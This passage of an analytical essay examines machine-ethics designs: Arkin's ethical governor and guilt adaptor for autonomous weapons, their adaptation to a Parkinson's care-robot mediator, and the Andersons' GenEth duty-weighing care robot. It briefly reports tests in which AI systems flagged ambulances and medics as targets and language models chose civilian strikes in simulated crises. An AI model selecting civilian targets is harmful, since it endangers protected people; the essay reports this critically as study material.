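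One reply is that software does not need a definition because it can learn from examples. People and neural networks can both recognise chairs without defining them. But chairs can be recognised by their appearance, whereas a photograph of the farmer may not contain the information that settles his status, and more training pictures would not solve that problem.

The third thing Sharkey found missing is common sense about what is happening on a battlefield, which he suspected no computer could supply. His suspicion now looks less certain, because today's models can describe a scene and reason about it. But they may not apply the law to what they see. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports a November test by the American company Vals AI, in which leading AI systems flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as strike targets. As part of the test, Vals AI showed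 14 systems an AI-generated image, once with a realistic scenario involving wounded people and medics and once as a scene from a computer game. A generated picture is a poor substitute for drone footage, and an army would probably use a specialised system. Even so, the result suggests that a model may recognise an ambulance and still flag it as a target.

Even accurate software can mislead the governor when civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose a town contains 20 fighters and 980 civilians, and the software correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians. A flagged person has only a 28 per cent chance of being a fighter, even though the software is 95 per cent accurate. If the governor used 95 per cent as its certainty, it could approve attacks on dozens of civilians. It should instead use the probability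 that a person flagged in that town is a fighter, which varies from one town to the next.

Little evidence from actual wars supports Arkin's expectation that machines will become better than people at identification. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of AI in US targeting in Somalia under Project Maven. He found that civilian harm had increased, and he found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase doesn't prove that the software was to blame, since other changes in the campaign may have contributed, but it also doesn't support the claim that more data processing protects civilians.

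Many people would also want more than a robot that behaves better than soldiers. In a survey Arkin's team ran for the Army project, 66 per cent of respondents favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a young, educated man with a positive attitude to robots, so the sample does not represent the public, but hostility to the technology is unlikely to explain the result.

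### Whether software can judge proportionality

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If a target is near a school with 200 children, the software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200, but this does not show that anyone should drop it. Sharkey thinks this decision requires a responsible human commander who can weigh the civilian deaths against the military advantage.

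The governor's search solves the easy problem. For the hard one, the governor relies on the necessity rating and the table of acceptable damage, which both come from people. Arkin confirmed to Weng that a human assigns a target's military necessity. This answers part of Sharkey's objection, because the robot applies a commander's judgement instead of making its own.

But the commander makes that judgement in advance. Proportionality depends on the advantage expected from a particular attack, and that advantage can disappear in an hour. A convoy carrying ammunition to a besieged town might deserve a rating of 4 in the morning. If the town surrenders at noon, destroying the convoy may achieve almost nothing, but a drone without a radio link will still use the morning's rating.

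The prototype's table is also too crude to handle Sharkey's example of the school. Its top category is "high" damage, which a rating of 5 permits, and it has no category for damage that no target could justify. Unless a separate prohibition protected the school, the table could treat the deaths of 50 children and the deaths of 200 the same way.

A designer could add more categories or set a maximum number of deaths. Armies already do something like this. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) bases one of its measures on the non-combatant casualty value, which military doctrine uses for the civilian harm expected from a strike. An explicit limit has one advantage over a commander's intuition because lawyers can examine it before the mission and investigators can examine it afterwards, but this does not make the limit right.

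Sharkey also objects to calling such software ethical. He imagines a care home owner who saves money by turning down the heating until the residents become dangerously cold. The authorities make him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision.

The comparison is fair as far as responsibility goes, but unlike a thermostat, a governor can report the rule behind each refusal. This lets a commander find out that a rule is wrong.

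### Keeping the missions narrow

Arkin's main reply to the claim that nobody can program the laws of war is that a robot doesn't need all of them. He told Weng that his team encoded only the laws and rules of engagement relevant to a narrow mission, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would restrict these robots to high-intensity combat between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency, where fighters often live among civilians.

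This makes the problem smaller, but some of his examples fit better than others. A sniper reveals himself by shooting, so a robot that fires back at the source of a shot has good evidence about its target. Clearing a building is much harder, because one room may hold a rifleman, the next a family, and another a wounded man trying to raise his hands. Civilians may also be present in a war between states, as the three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia gas station show.

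Wood goes further than Arkin and argues that Sharkey and other critics have misread the duty of distinction. In his view, the law mainly regulates how people use weapons, not what the weapons can recognise. Many navies have automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. These guns cannot tell a civilian from a combatant, but they seldom need to, because they fire at missiles at sea. A commander who used a similarly undiscriminating weapon in a crowded market would break the law by choosing to use it there.

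Wood is right that a robot need not understand distinction for someone to use it lawfully. But his argument supports autonomous weapons in general better than it supports the governor. The commander needs the filter to work when many civilians are present, which is when identification is least reliable. When there are no civilians, the filter makes little difference.

Wounded and surrendering soldiers are a problem even on a battlefield without civilians. Under the First Additional Protocol, an attacker must spare anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a robot's failure to recognise such a person is no excuse. Wood says that the attacker must either be able to recognise incapacity or be restricted to attacking enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. A governor could enforce the second option by, for example, allowing attacks only on tanks that are moving or guns that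 are firing. Such a rule requires positive evidence that the enemy is still fighting, so it avoids the problem of the unmapped clinic, at least for wounded and surrendering soldiers.

### Law in software since 2025

Researchers have made progress on another of Sharkey's complaints, that the governor had no way to resolve conflicts between laws. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic. A deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and in a defeasible one, a rule holds unless a conflicting rule of higher priority also applies.

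In the cemetery case, one rule could forbid attacks on cultural property, and a higher-ranking rule could permit them, within limits, when the enemy is firing from it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a similar structure, in which each rule has a basic obligation and a list of conditions under which a different obligation replaces it. Neither system encodes the laws of war, and both require someone to have foreseen the exception and ranked it.

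*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* combines neural networks, which can adapt to a changing battlefield, with explicit legal rules that people can inspect. The design covers the whole process of choosing and attacking a target. The legal tests use the same inputs, which keeps them consistent but also means that one mistaken identification can cause errors in several tests at once.

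*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent proposal most similar to Arkin's governor. A military planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply. Software on the machine would check each act against these rules and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. For some classes of attack, several officers would each have to give permission through separate systems. If the machine lost contact, it would keep its authority only within the plan's limits on area, time and target type. This would help with the convoy whose importance changed at noon, because the planner could make the authority to attack expire before then.

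The proposal also has the software reject intelligence whose origin it cannot verify. This protects against forged data, but a genuine photograph can still mislead. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Blycha and colleagues, writing seventeen years after Arkin's prototype, leave the difficult case of lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

A governor has more unlawful attacks to block when a language model plans the military action. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions for the countries involved. All three selected civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the figures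 are no guide to current systems, but they show that the choice of planner can change how often a filter has to block an attack. A fixed rule against striking a listed hospital would apply equally to every planner.

Companies that build real weapons have mostly taken a different approach. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes American software for drones that fly alongside crewed fighter aircraft. Its safeguards include human supervisors who can intervene, records of what the software did, and monitors that keep it within tested limits or return control to a person. The monitors resemble a governor in structure, but they don't check whether a proposed attack is lawful. Mako warns that operators may trust the software's recommendations too readily, and that frequent updates make it hard to keep records current.

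His later article, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), examines L-Spike, Harop and SkyStriker, three Israeli weapons that can circle over an area before striking. Public material describes operators who watch the video, authorise the attack and can call it off, but it does not describe fixed thresholds for distinction or proportionality that an outsider could audit. Relying on the operator can work while there is time to think and a good radio link. Mako finds few independent technical safeguards for when the link is jammed or attacks come quickly.

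A governor, even a limited one, would be most useful in these conditions. If the operator had lost contact, it could still block an attack on a hospital marked on its map, but it could not protect a surrendering man if the drone's camera had failed to pick up his raised hands.

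## Simulated guilt, shame and empathy

The governor checks an attack before it happens, so it can approve one that turns out much worse than predicted. Arkin's team designed a second component, the ethical adaptor, to deal with this. It assesses the damage after each attack and restricts what the robot can do next when a number representing guilt rises. The group later reworked both components for a robot that would help people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers get along, and added numbers for shame and empathy.

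### How the guilt variable works

Before an attack, the governor predicts the harm it will do. Afterwards the robot estimates the actual harm from its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It does this separately for civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases the guilt variable. Criticism from the robot's operators can also increase this variable.

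Arkin and colleagues adapted their formula from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, whose model gives the probability that a person will feel guilty in a particular situation. The adaptor uses a similar expression to calculate an amount of guilt:

guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the situation score, which measures how bad the outcome was. The threshold θ is fixed for each robot at the start of the mission, and a higher threshold means less guilt for the same outcome. The scaling factor a lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. The situation score is itself a weighted sum:

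β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ

The four n terms are friendly casualties, civilian casualties, excess civilian casualties and excess building damage, where "excess" means beyond what the target's importance allowed. Each σ is the weight for one of these terms, and τ is an adjustment from the operator.

Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that "guilt" refers only to the value of this variable and does not imply that the robot feels anything. They chose guilt over shame because psychologists associate guilt with a particular act and shame with the whole self. A person who feels guilty about something she did can try to do better next time.

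The guilt variable can only rise during a mission, unless an operator overrides it. The adaptor sorts the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and gives each class a guilt limit. The most destructive class has the lowest limit, so the robot loses those weapons first. When guilt reaches the maximum, the robot loses all its weapons, though it can stay in the field for work such as reconnaissance. It gets them back only after a review at the end of the mission, or if an operator explicitly takes responsibility for an override and accepts an outside review of that decision.

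### The published example

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, and its maximum guilt is 100. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two civilians, and the helicopter detects that the bomb also badly damaged a nearby building. The adaptor counts each kind of harm as one step worse than predicted.

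| Harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Excess civilian casualties | 1 step | 50 | 50 |
| Excess building damage | 1 step | 25 | 25 |
| Situation score | | | 77 |

The mission is of medium importance, so the scaling factor is 0.75 and guilt rises by 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. (The published calculation omits θ and τ, in effect setting both to zero.) This takes the robot past the limit for its bombs, and the adaptor disables them. The robot attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles and again harms more civilians than it predicted. Its guilt reaches 100, and it can no longer attack anything.

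The adaptor worked as designed, but taking away the bombs did not prevent the second group of casualties. The underlying mistake was a bad prediction, which the adaptor doesn't correct. If the robot wrongly classifies the houses near its targets as empty, it will make the same error when it fires a smaller weapon. The design includes a review after the mission that could turn such errors into new prohibitions, but the team had not built it. Arkin told Weng that they had kept machine learning out of the military system for fear that a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field. This precaution is sensible, but it means the robot can respond to its mistakes during a mission only by giving up weapons.

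The calculation also depends on someone finding the dead. Without ground forces nearby, the robot would have had information only about the building, and its guilt value would have risen by 0.75 × 25 = 18.75.

Arkin and colleagues chose arbitrary weights to demonstrate the software and say these are not recommendations, but the example shows what a designer would have to decide. One friendly casualty disarms this robot immediately. A civilian death within the permitted limit adds 1 to the score, while one step of excess building damage adds 25.

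A designer would also have to decide whether deaths that the robot predicted should count. The adaptor starts its calculation only when the harm exceeds the prediction, so an attack that was expected to kill five civilians and did would add nothing to the robot's guilt variable. A soldier might feel guilty about those five deaths even if the attack was lawful.

### Whether importance should reduce guilt

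The same attack produces different amounts of guilt depending on the mission's priority. The table uses the published scaling factors and assumes the robot repeats exactly the same mistake.

| Importance of mission | Scaling factor | Guilt after one attack | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | Maximum | Maximum |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | Maximum | Maximum |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 77 | Maximum |

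On a high-priority mission, then, the robot could kill six civilians in this way before it lost all its weapons, compared with four on other missions.

The discount has some justification. The law accepts more incidental harm when the expected military gain is greater. Disarming a robot in the middle of an important mission could also cost lives, for example if the robot is the only thing protecting a column of refugees.

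But the formula already accounts for importance, because the two heavily weighted terms count only the harm beyond what the target's importance allowed. The scaling factor then discounts this excess as well. It also makes the variable less useful as a warning. Two unexpected deaths are equally good evidence that the robot's predictions are unreliable, whether or not the mission is important. An important mission may also involve bigger weapons and a higher limit on civilian harm, so the next bad prediction could do more harm.

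A better design would leave the scaling factor at 1 and rely on the override. If the refugees needed protection, a commander could rearm the robot and take responsibility for that decision. The discount keeps the robot armed without anyone having to decide that the risk is worth taking.

Arkin and colleagues defend the adaptor by arguing that a robot able to "throw down one's arms" after unexpected harm is better than one that cannot. This seems right because, although badly chosen numbers might make the adaptor act too late, it can never give the robot more weapons than it started with.

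### From the battlefield to Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease gradually takes away control over movement, including in the face. The resulting loss of expression, called facial masking, can make a patient look blank when she is cheerful or interested. Even experienced caregivers tend to judge such patients as more depressed, less sociable and less mentally able than they are, and may treat them accordingly. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2014) describe a project to prevent this with a robot that would help convey what the patient feels. The US National Science Foundation funded the project for five years. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin lists the ethical architecture he had developed for the military among the project's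 components.

The two military components were given different jobs. In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim explains that the adaptor looks for a growing mismatch between the patient's feelings and the caregiver's response, and uses gestures to correct it. The governor handles more extreme situations, such as shouting, and can use speech as well as gestures.

Shim and Arkin (2015) kept most of the military governor's structure in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. They replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each linked to a set of responses, because a mediator has to choose something to say or do, not just allow or block an attack.

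They also changed whose behaviour the software evaluates. The military governor restrains the robot, while the intervening governor monitors two people and tries to restrain them.

| Rule | What triggers it | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its average for the first few minutes | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | The patient uses too many offensive words | The same |
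| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | The same |
| Silence | The patient says too little for too long | Ask whether the patient feels bad, or tell a joke |
| Leaving | A sensor finds the patient's seat empty for too long | Ask the patient to come back |
| Safety | The situation matches a known risk to either person | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

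Safety takes priority over the other rules. If one response fails, the robot remembers this and tries another.

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient, so a caregiver could shout, swear and interrupt without triggering any rule, as long as nobody was at risk. This is odd in a project meant to protect patients from their caregivers' misjudgements. Arkin told Weng that the rules covered both people and came from occupational therapy, the profession that helps people carry out everyday activities. The rules about silence and leaving do draw on occupational therapy material about rapport, but the sources cited for the three rules about anger are a manual for outpatient treatment of substance abuse and general advice on handling angry people. Advice written for staff facing an angry client is likely to treat the client's behaviour as the problem, which may explain the rules' focus on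 the patient.

An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's responses should not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the rules, but a patient who is angry with good reason may still resent a robot that tells her to calm down. The rule about leaving also treats staying in the session as an obligation, although a competent adult is normally free to walk out.

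A more basic problem with the silence rule is that Parkinson's disease often makes a person's voice quieter, so the robot might mistake this symptom for withdrawal. Caregivers make a similar mistake when they interpret a blank face as depression.

### Estimating shame and empathy

Some affronts to dignity are much less obvious than shouting. Arkin told Weng that "the hard part is recognizing when dignity is being abridged". *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2015) proposed recognising such cases by comparing the patient's shame with the caregiver's empathy. Each would be a weighted sum, as guilt is in the military adaptor.

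The shame score has five parts: whether the patient feels out of place, feels that others don't accept her, faces ridicule, sees herself as flawed, and has the flaw confirmed when she fails at an ordinary task in front of someone. The main evidence is what she says. Earlier research found that people with Parkinson's used more negative language when they discussed frustrating activities, but their nonverbal behaviour did not change significantly. The software would count words such as "nervous" and "deserted" and look for supporting signs, including an averted gaze, changes in heart rate and a tremor that had worsened since the conversation began.

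To score empathy, the software would analyse the caregiver's face, voice, posture and words. A stock phrase such as "How awful" gets a low score. Naming the patient's feeling, as in "You seem upset", gets a higher one because it suggests that the caregiver has understood. Praising the patient also counts towards the score.

After each exchange in which the patient shows shame, the robot subtracts the caregiver's empathy score from the patient's shame score and adds the result to a running total. Suppose shame is 6 and empathy is 2 in the first exchange, then 5 and 3 in the second. The total is 4 after the first exchange and 6 after the second. If the limit were 5, the robot would now give the caregiver a nonverbal cue. Unlike the military guilt variable, which can only rise, this total falls when empathy exceeds shame. The robot would also act if the total fell too far, since a caregiver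 can show more empathy than the situation calls for.

Pettinati and Arkin left the real weights and limits to later studies, but choosing them may be easier than measuring shame. The research they cite on recognising emotions from heart rate and similar signals used healthy people. Any stress, including annoyance at the robot, can worsen a Parkinson's tremor. A patient who is too ashamed to talk about her illness would give the software few words to count.

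The adaptor's wartime task was difficult too, but nobody can count a patient's shame the way investigators can eventually count the people a bomb killed. The nearest substitute is to ask the patient afterwards, and she may not want to say.

### Tests with people

The robot would do harm if its presence made patients less willing to talk. Pettinati, Arkin and Shim (2016) recruited 50 people, mostly from the Georgia Tech community, and analysed data from 44 of them, whose average age was 25. An interviewer asked each person twelve personal questions with one of three objects present: a small humanoid robot that turned its head towards whoever was speaking, the same model standing still, or a stuffed toy robot. A hidden experimenter controlled the head movements.

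Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the robot seemed to be listening. The average was 3.75 for the attentive robot, 2.33 for the motionless one and 2.25 for the toy. How much participants revealed about themselves did not differ significantly between the groups. This is mildly encouraging, but with only 13 to 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The interviewer had also introduced the robot as an instrument, and it did nothing except look. People might be more guarded around a robot that reacted to what they said.

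To evaluate the intervening governor, Shim's team programmed a humanoid robot with the rules, filmed it intervening in staged situations and interviewed people aged 60 or older about the videos. Such interviews can show whether older people find a response appropriate, but they are weaker evidence of how someone would react during a real argument.

In February 2017, Arkin told Weng that the group had not yet tested the governor with Parkinson's patients. Its partners at Tufts University did study a preliminary question, whether patients would accept a robot in their treatment. In *Reactions of People with Parkinson’s Disease to a Robot Interviewer*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen asked people with the disease for their opinions after they had discussed their health with a robot and with a human, but the study did not test mediation.

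In *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin (2018) replaced the group's earlier scores for shame and empathy with six yes-or-no problem states for the robot to recognize. They took the idea from a school of mediation that describes conflict as a cycle in which both people feel weak and cut off from each other. In the state called insensitivity, the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive, and in the one called negativity, the patient withdraws or pushes the caregiver away. The other four cover mixed or missing emotional signals from either person, and either person's failure to respond to the other's feelings. The robot would address the most important problem first, for example by encouraging the caregiver to show empathy.

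Pettinati and Arkin (2019) tested whether software could detect two of these states. They recorded 31 Georgia Tech students and analysed 28. Each student spent fifteen minutes preparing an argument about a law allowing concealed guns on campus. Each student's partner was a member of the research team who posed as another participant, took the opposite side and dismissed the student's views. Half the students had the more powerful role of presenting the final argument, which supposedly determined both people's pay. A robot in the room made small movements unrelated to the conversation.

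The software used a microphone and a webcam to track how loudly and quickly the students spoke, how broken up their speech was, and whether they faced their partner. Pettinati and Arkin compared its output with labels that two human raters had agreed on.

| State | Share of the software's detections that were correct | Share of actual cases it detected | Agreement between human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
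| Negativity | 42% | 38.5% | 0.53 |
| Insensitivity | 52% | 21% | 0.55 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A robot relying on this software would miss nearly four in five cases of insensitivity, and about half of its interventions against insensitivity would be mistaken.

Some of the errors look fixable. The student's microphone sometimes picked up the partner's voice, and the webcam lost track of some faces. The software also misclassified loud, fast, excited speech as hostile, and it missed hostile remarks made in a flat voice because it did not analyse the words. Today's language models could help with that.

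The disagreement between the human raters is harder to fix. Even with written guides and practice together, they agreed only moderately about what they saw. Better software would still need a reliable standard to learn from. People with Parkinson's would probably be harder to read than these students, since the disease suppresses the signals that the software used.

The control structure was fairly easy to adapt from weapons to care, because in both settings software can test statements against rules, keep a running total and act when the total reaches a limit. The hard part was recognising a loss of dignity, much as target identification was for the military governor.

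Pettinati and Arkin concluded that the robot's early interventions should be positive and assume nothing about how anyone feels. The robot might encourage both people to speak, and wait until it had detected a problem several times before drawing attention to anyone's emotions. Inviting someone to speak unnecessarily does little harm, but telling a calm patient to calm down could humiliate her.

Pettinati's doctoral research later compared a robot that intervened on its own with one that ignored the conversation. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Michael Pettinati* (2020) says the system was partially implemented and reports that the results show "the potential for robots to make positive differences" in how people communicate.

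## Weighing duties in a care robot

A governor can block unacceptable actions, but it doesn't rank the acceptable ones. A care robot often needs a ranking. If a patient refuses a pill, for example, asking again, dropping the subject and telling a nurse may all be permissible. Susan and Michael Anderson developed a program called GenEth to handle such choices. It derives a rule from ethicists' verdicts on example cases, and the robot uses that rule to work out which possible action is best.

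GenEth relies on the idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in a given case. People should generally keep their promises, for example, but they should break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. The philosopher W. D. Ross set out this approach in 1930. Anderson and Anderson write in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that the approach's defenders never supplied a rule for settling conflicts, but held that it is intuitively obvious which duty should prevail in a particular case. GenEth uses these intuitive judgments as data and searches for a rule that fits them.

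### From verdicts to a rule

The program represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates the duty, and zero if the duty isn't involved. Suppose a patient will come to harm if she misses a dose. Notifying her overseer, such as a nurse or doctor, scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting her autonomy. Not notifying the overseer reverses both scores.

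GenEth then subtracts one action's scores from the other's to get duty differentials, which measure how much better one action satisfies each duty than the other. Here notifying is 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy.

*GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013), the first description of the program, works through several cases in which a patient refuses her medicine and the robot must decide whether to notify the overseer. The differentials below are the preferred action's scores minus the other action's.

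| What the medicine does | Ethicist's verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Makes her a little more comfortable | Do not notify | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Makes debilitating symptoms vanish | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule to separate right examples from wrong ones. The ethicist's verdicts are the right examples. The program creates the wrong ones by swapping the two actions, which reverses every sign in the row. It starts with a rule so general that it covers every example, then tightens it only enough to exclude the wrong ones.

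With only the harm case and one duty, the harm differential can range from −2 to +2. Under the opening rule, an action is preferable if its differential is at least −2, which is true of every action. GenEth raises this lower bound to −1. That excludes the wrong verdict, at −2, but still includes the right one, at +2, so the program stops.

A bound of −1 is still too loose. If two actions were equally harmful, the differential would be 0 in both directions, and each action would count as better than the other under the rule. Adding such ties as wrong examples would raise the bound to 1. The Andersons therefore treat the rule's results for untested cases as provisional.

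Sometimes raising the bounds far enough to exclude the wrong verdicts would also exclude a right one. The program then adds a separate clause to cover the verdict it has lost, and raises the bounds in that clause too. After the three cases in the table, the rule is that one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- Harm clause: it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm.
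- Benefit clause: it scores at least 3 points higher on benefit.
- Autonomy clause: it scores no more than 1 point lower on harm, no more than 3 points lower on benefit and no more than 1 point lower on autonomy.

In plain words, the robot should respect a refusal unless this would let the patient come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

### What a contradiction reveals

GenEth starts with no list of duties and builds one from the ethicist's answers. In the case about comfort, the ethicist preferred not to notify, even though the patient lost a benefit as a result. The program first inferred a duty to minimise benefit and prompted the ethicist to confirm it. The ethicist rejected it and, when prompted for what made the preferred action better, answered that it respected the patient's choice. This answer became the duty to maximise autonomy.

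The scale for benefit originally ran from −1 to +1. On that scale, the case about debilitating symptoms had the same scores as the case about comfort, but the opposite verdict, so no rule based on the scores could produce both verdicts. The ethicist had to change one verdict or find a difference between the cases, and chose to extend the scale to run from −2 to +2, so that a considerable benefit could count for more than a small one.

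In another case, the medicine again offers only a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder. The ethicist thought the robot should notify the overseer, which contradicted the verdict about comfort. A finer scale would not have resolved the contradiction, because the benefit was just as small in both cases. The difference was the patient's silence, so the ethicist added a duty to maximise interaction. The program then added a clause that prefers an action scoring at least 1 point higher on this duty.

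This requirement for consistency is one of the method's best features. Someone who wants to treat two residents differently must name the difference, which makes an arbitrary preference harder to hide. But the program can't determine whether the difference should matter. If an ethicist thought that a resident's rudeness justified ignoring her wishes, GenEth could record rudeness as an ethically relevant feature and find a rule that fit that judgment.

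### A refused pill at three moments

The published cases compare two actions. The example below adds a third, reminding the resident again, and applies the three-clause rule to every pair of actions. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the Andersons' papers. Each cell lists the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| Situation | Remind again | Accept | Notify | Best action |
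|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has just said no, and the dose can wait | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −1 | Accept |
| An hour later, she is about to lose a considerable benefit | 0, +2, +1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Remind again |
| She has refused twice, and missing the dose will now harm her | −1, −2, −1 | −1, −2, +1 | +1, +2, −1 | Notify |

Just after the refusal, only her autonomy is at stake, and accepting the refusal scores 2 points higher on it than reminding her or notifying. An hour later, reminding her scores 4 points higher on benefit than accepting, which satisfies the benefit clause. Reminding is also preferable to notifying, because it scores the same on harm and benefit and 2 points higher on autonomy. After the second refusal, notifying scores 2 points better on harm than either of the other actions, so the harm clause alone is enough to prefer it.

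Anderson and Anderson imagine a similar sequence for a future robot called ETHEL. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts the delay. It returns when the doctor's instructions indicate that he will soon be in pain. He ignores the robot. It explains the problem, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse.

The result in this example is sensitive to small changes in the scores. Suppose the reminder an hour later scored 0 on autonomy instead of +1 because the resident finds it mildly annoying. Notifying the nurse would then be only 1 point worse on autonomy, which the autonomy clause allows. Under the rule, each action would be preferable to the other, so the robot could choose either. A one-point change in someone's estimate of her annoyance would mean that the robot might go straight to the nurse, when it would otherwise have been sure to remind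 her.

The tie arises because the autonomy gap was 2 points in every training case, so the program never had to raise the bound above −1. An ethicist who noticed the problem could fix it by adding a case with a gap of 1 point.

### The Nao robot's seven duties

The Andersons' first Nao robot weighed three duties: preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. The later version has seven. It must also honour commitments, stay ready for work, avoid long periods without interaction and keep the patient from staying immobile too long. It chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging her, warning her that it will notify the overseer, notifying the overseer, and going back to look for tasks. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical version.

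Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how it decides:

1. It reduces its sensor data and instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low, whether it is time for medicine and whether the patient has refused.
2. A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about these perceptions, gives each action a score on each duty.
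3. A rule with ten clauses compares the actions in pairs and sorts them.
4. The robot carries out the action at the top of the list.

Charging therefore competes with care. In an example from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), the robot is due to give a reminder. Reminding scores +1 on honouring commitments, and every other action scores −1. The robot ranks reminding first because of this difference, even though charging scores 2 points higher than reminding on readiness and looking for tasks scores 2 points higher on the patient's good.

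Liao and colleagues also publish the scores for a case in which the robot has a full battery and the patient has refused after a reminder. The six actions appear below in the rule's order, and all score 0 on interaction and immobility.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
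| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning the patient ranks first, by a single point of autonomy. It is reasonable to give her a chance to reconsider before the robot reports her, but "take it or I'll tell the doctor" also puts pressure on her. Some residents might prefer the robot to tell the doctor without warning them first. Reminding her again ranks last, whereas ETHEL makes a second attempt before involving a nurse.

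None of the ten perceptions records what the medicine is for. A robot relying only on these perceptions would give a refused vitamin and a refused heart drug the same scores. The first Nao handled this better. As the Andersons explained in Scientific American, the overseer entered the maximum harm from missing the medicine, the maximum good from taking it, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. The robot used these to update its scores over time.

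The way GenEth learns also leaves a gap in the ten-clause rule. One clause prefers an action that is at least 2 points better at preventing immobility, provided it is not much worse on commitments or the patient's good. Its bound for harm is −4, the lowest possible, because no training case forced the program to raise it. Suppose a woman has been sitting still for hours and complains of chest pain. If chatting to her scored 2 points higher on preventing immobility and calling a nurse scored 4 points higher on preventing harm, with everything else equal, the rule would select chatting. The decision tree might never produce those scores, but nothing in the rule prevents this mistake.

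It would be safer to start the bound for harm high and lower it only when an ethicist supplied a case that justified doing so. The rule would then cover fewer of the cases that nobody entered, though covering them is supposed to be the advantage of a general rule. The robot would more often have no verdict and have to ask a person, which seems acceptable in a care home.

The existing robot also treats its perceptions as facts. If a fault made the battery register as both low and fully charged, the robot would not detect the conflict. Liao and colleagues propose adding a layer of formal argument that would detect it. The same layer could explain a decision by identifying the clause that ranked one action above another. If a nurse found the robot chatting to the woman with chest pain, she could use that explanation to find the clause that needed repair.

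### The test with five ethicists

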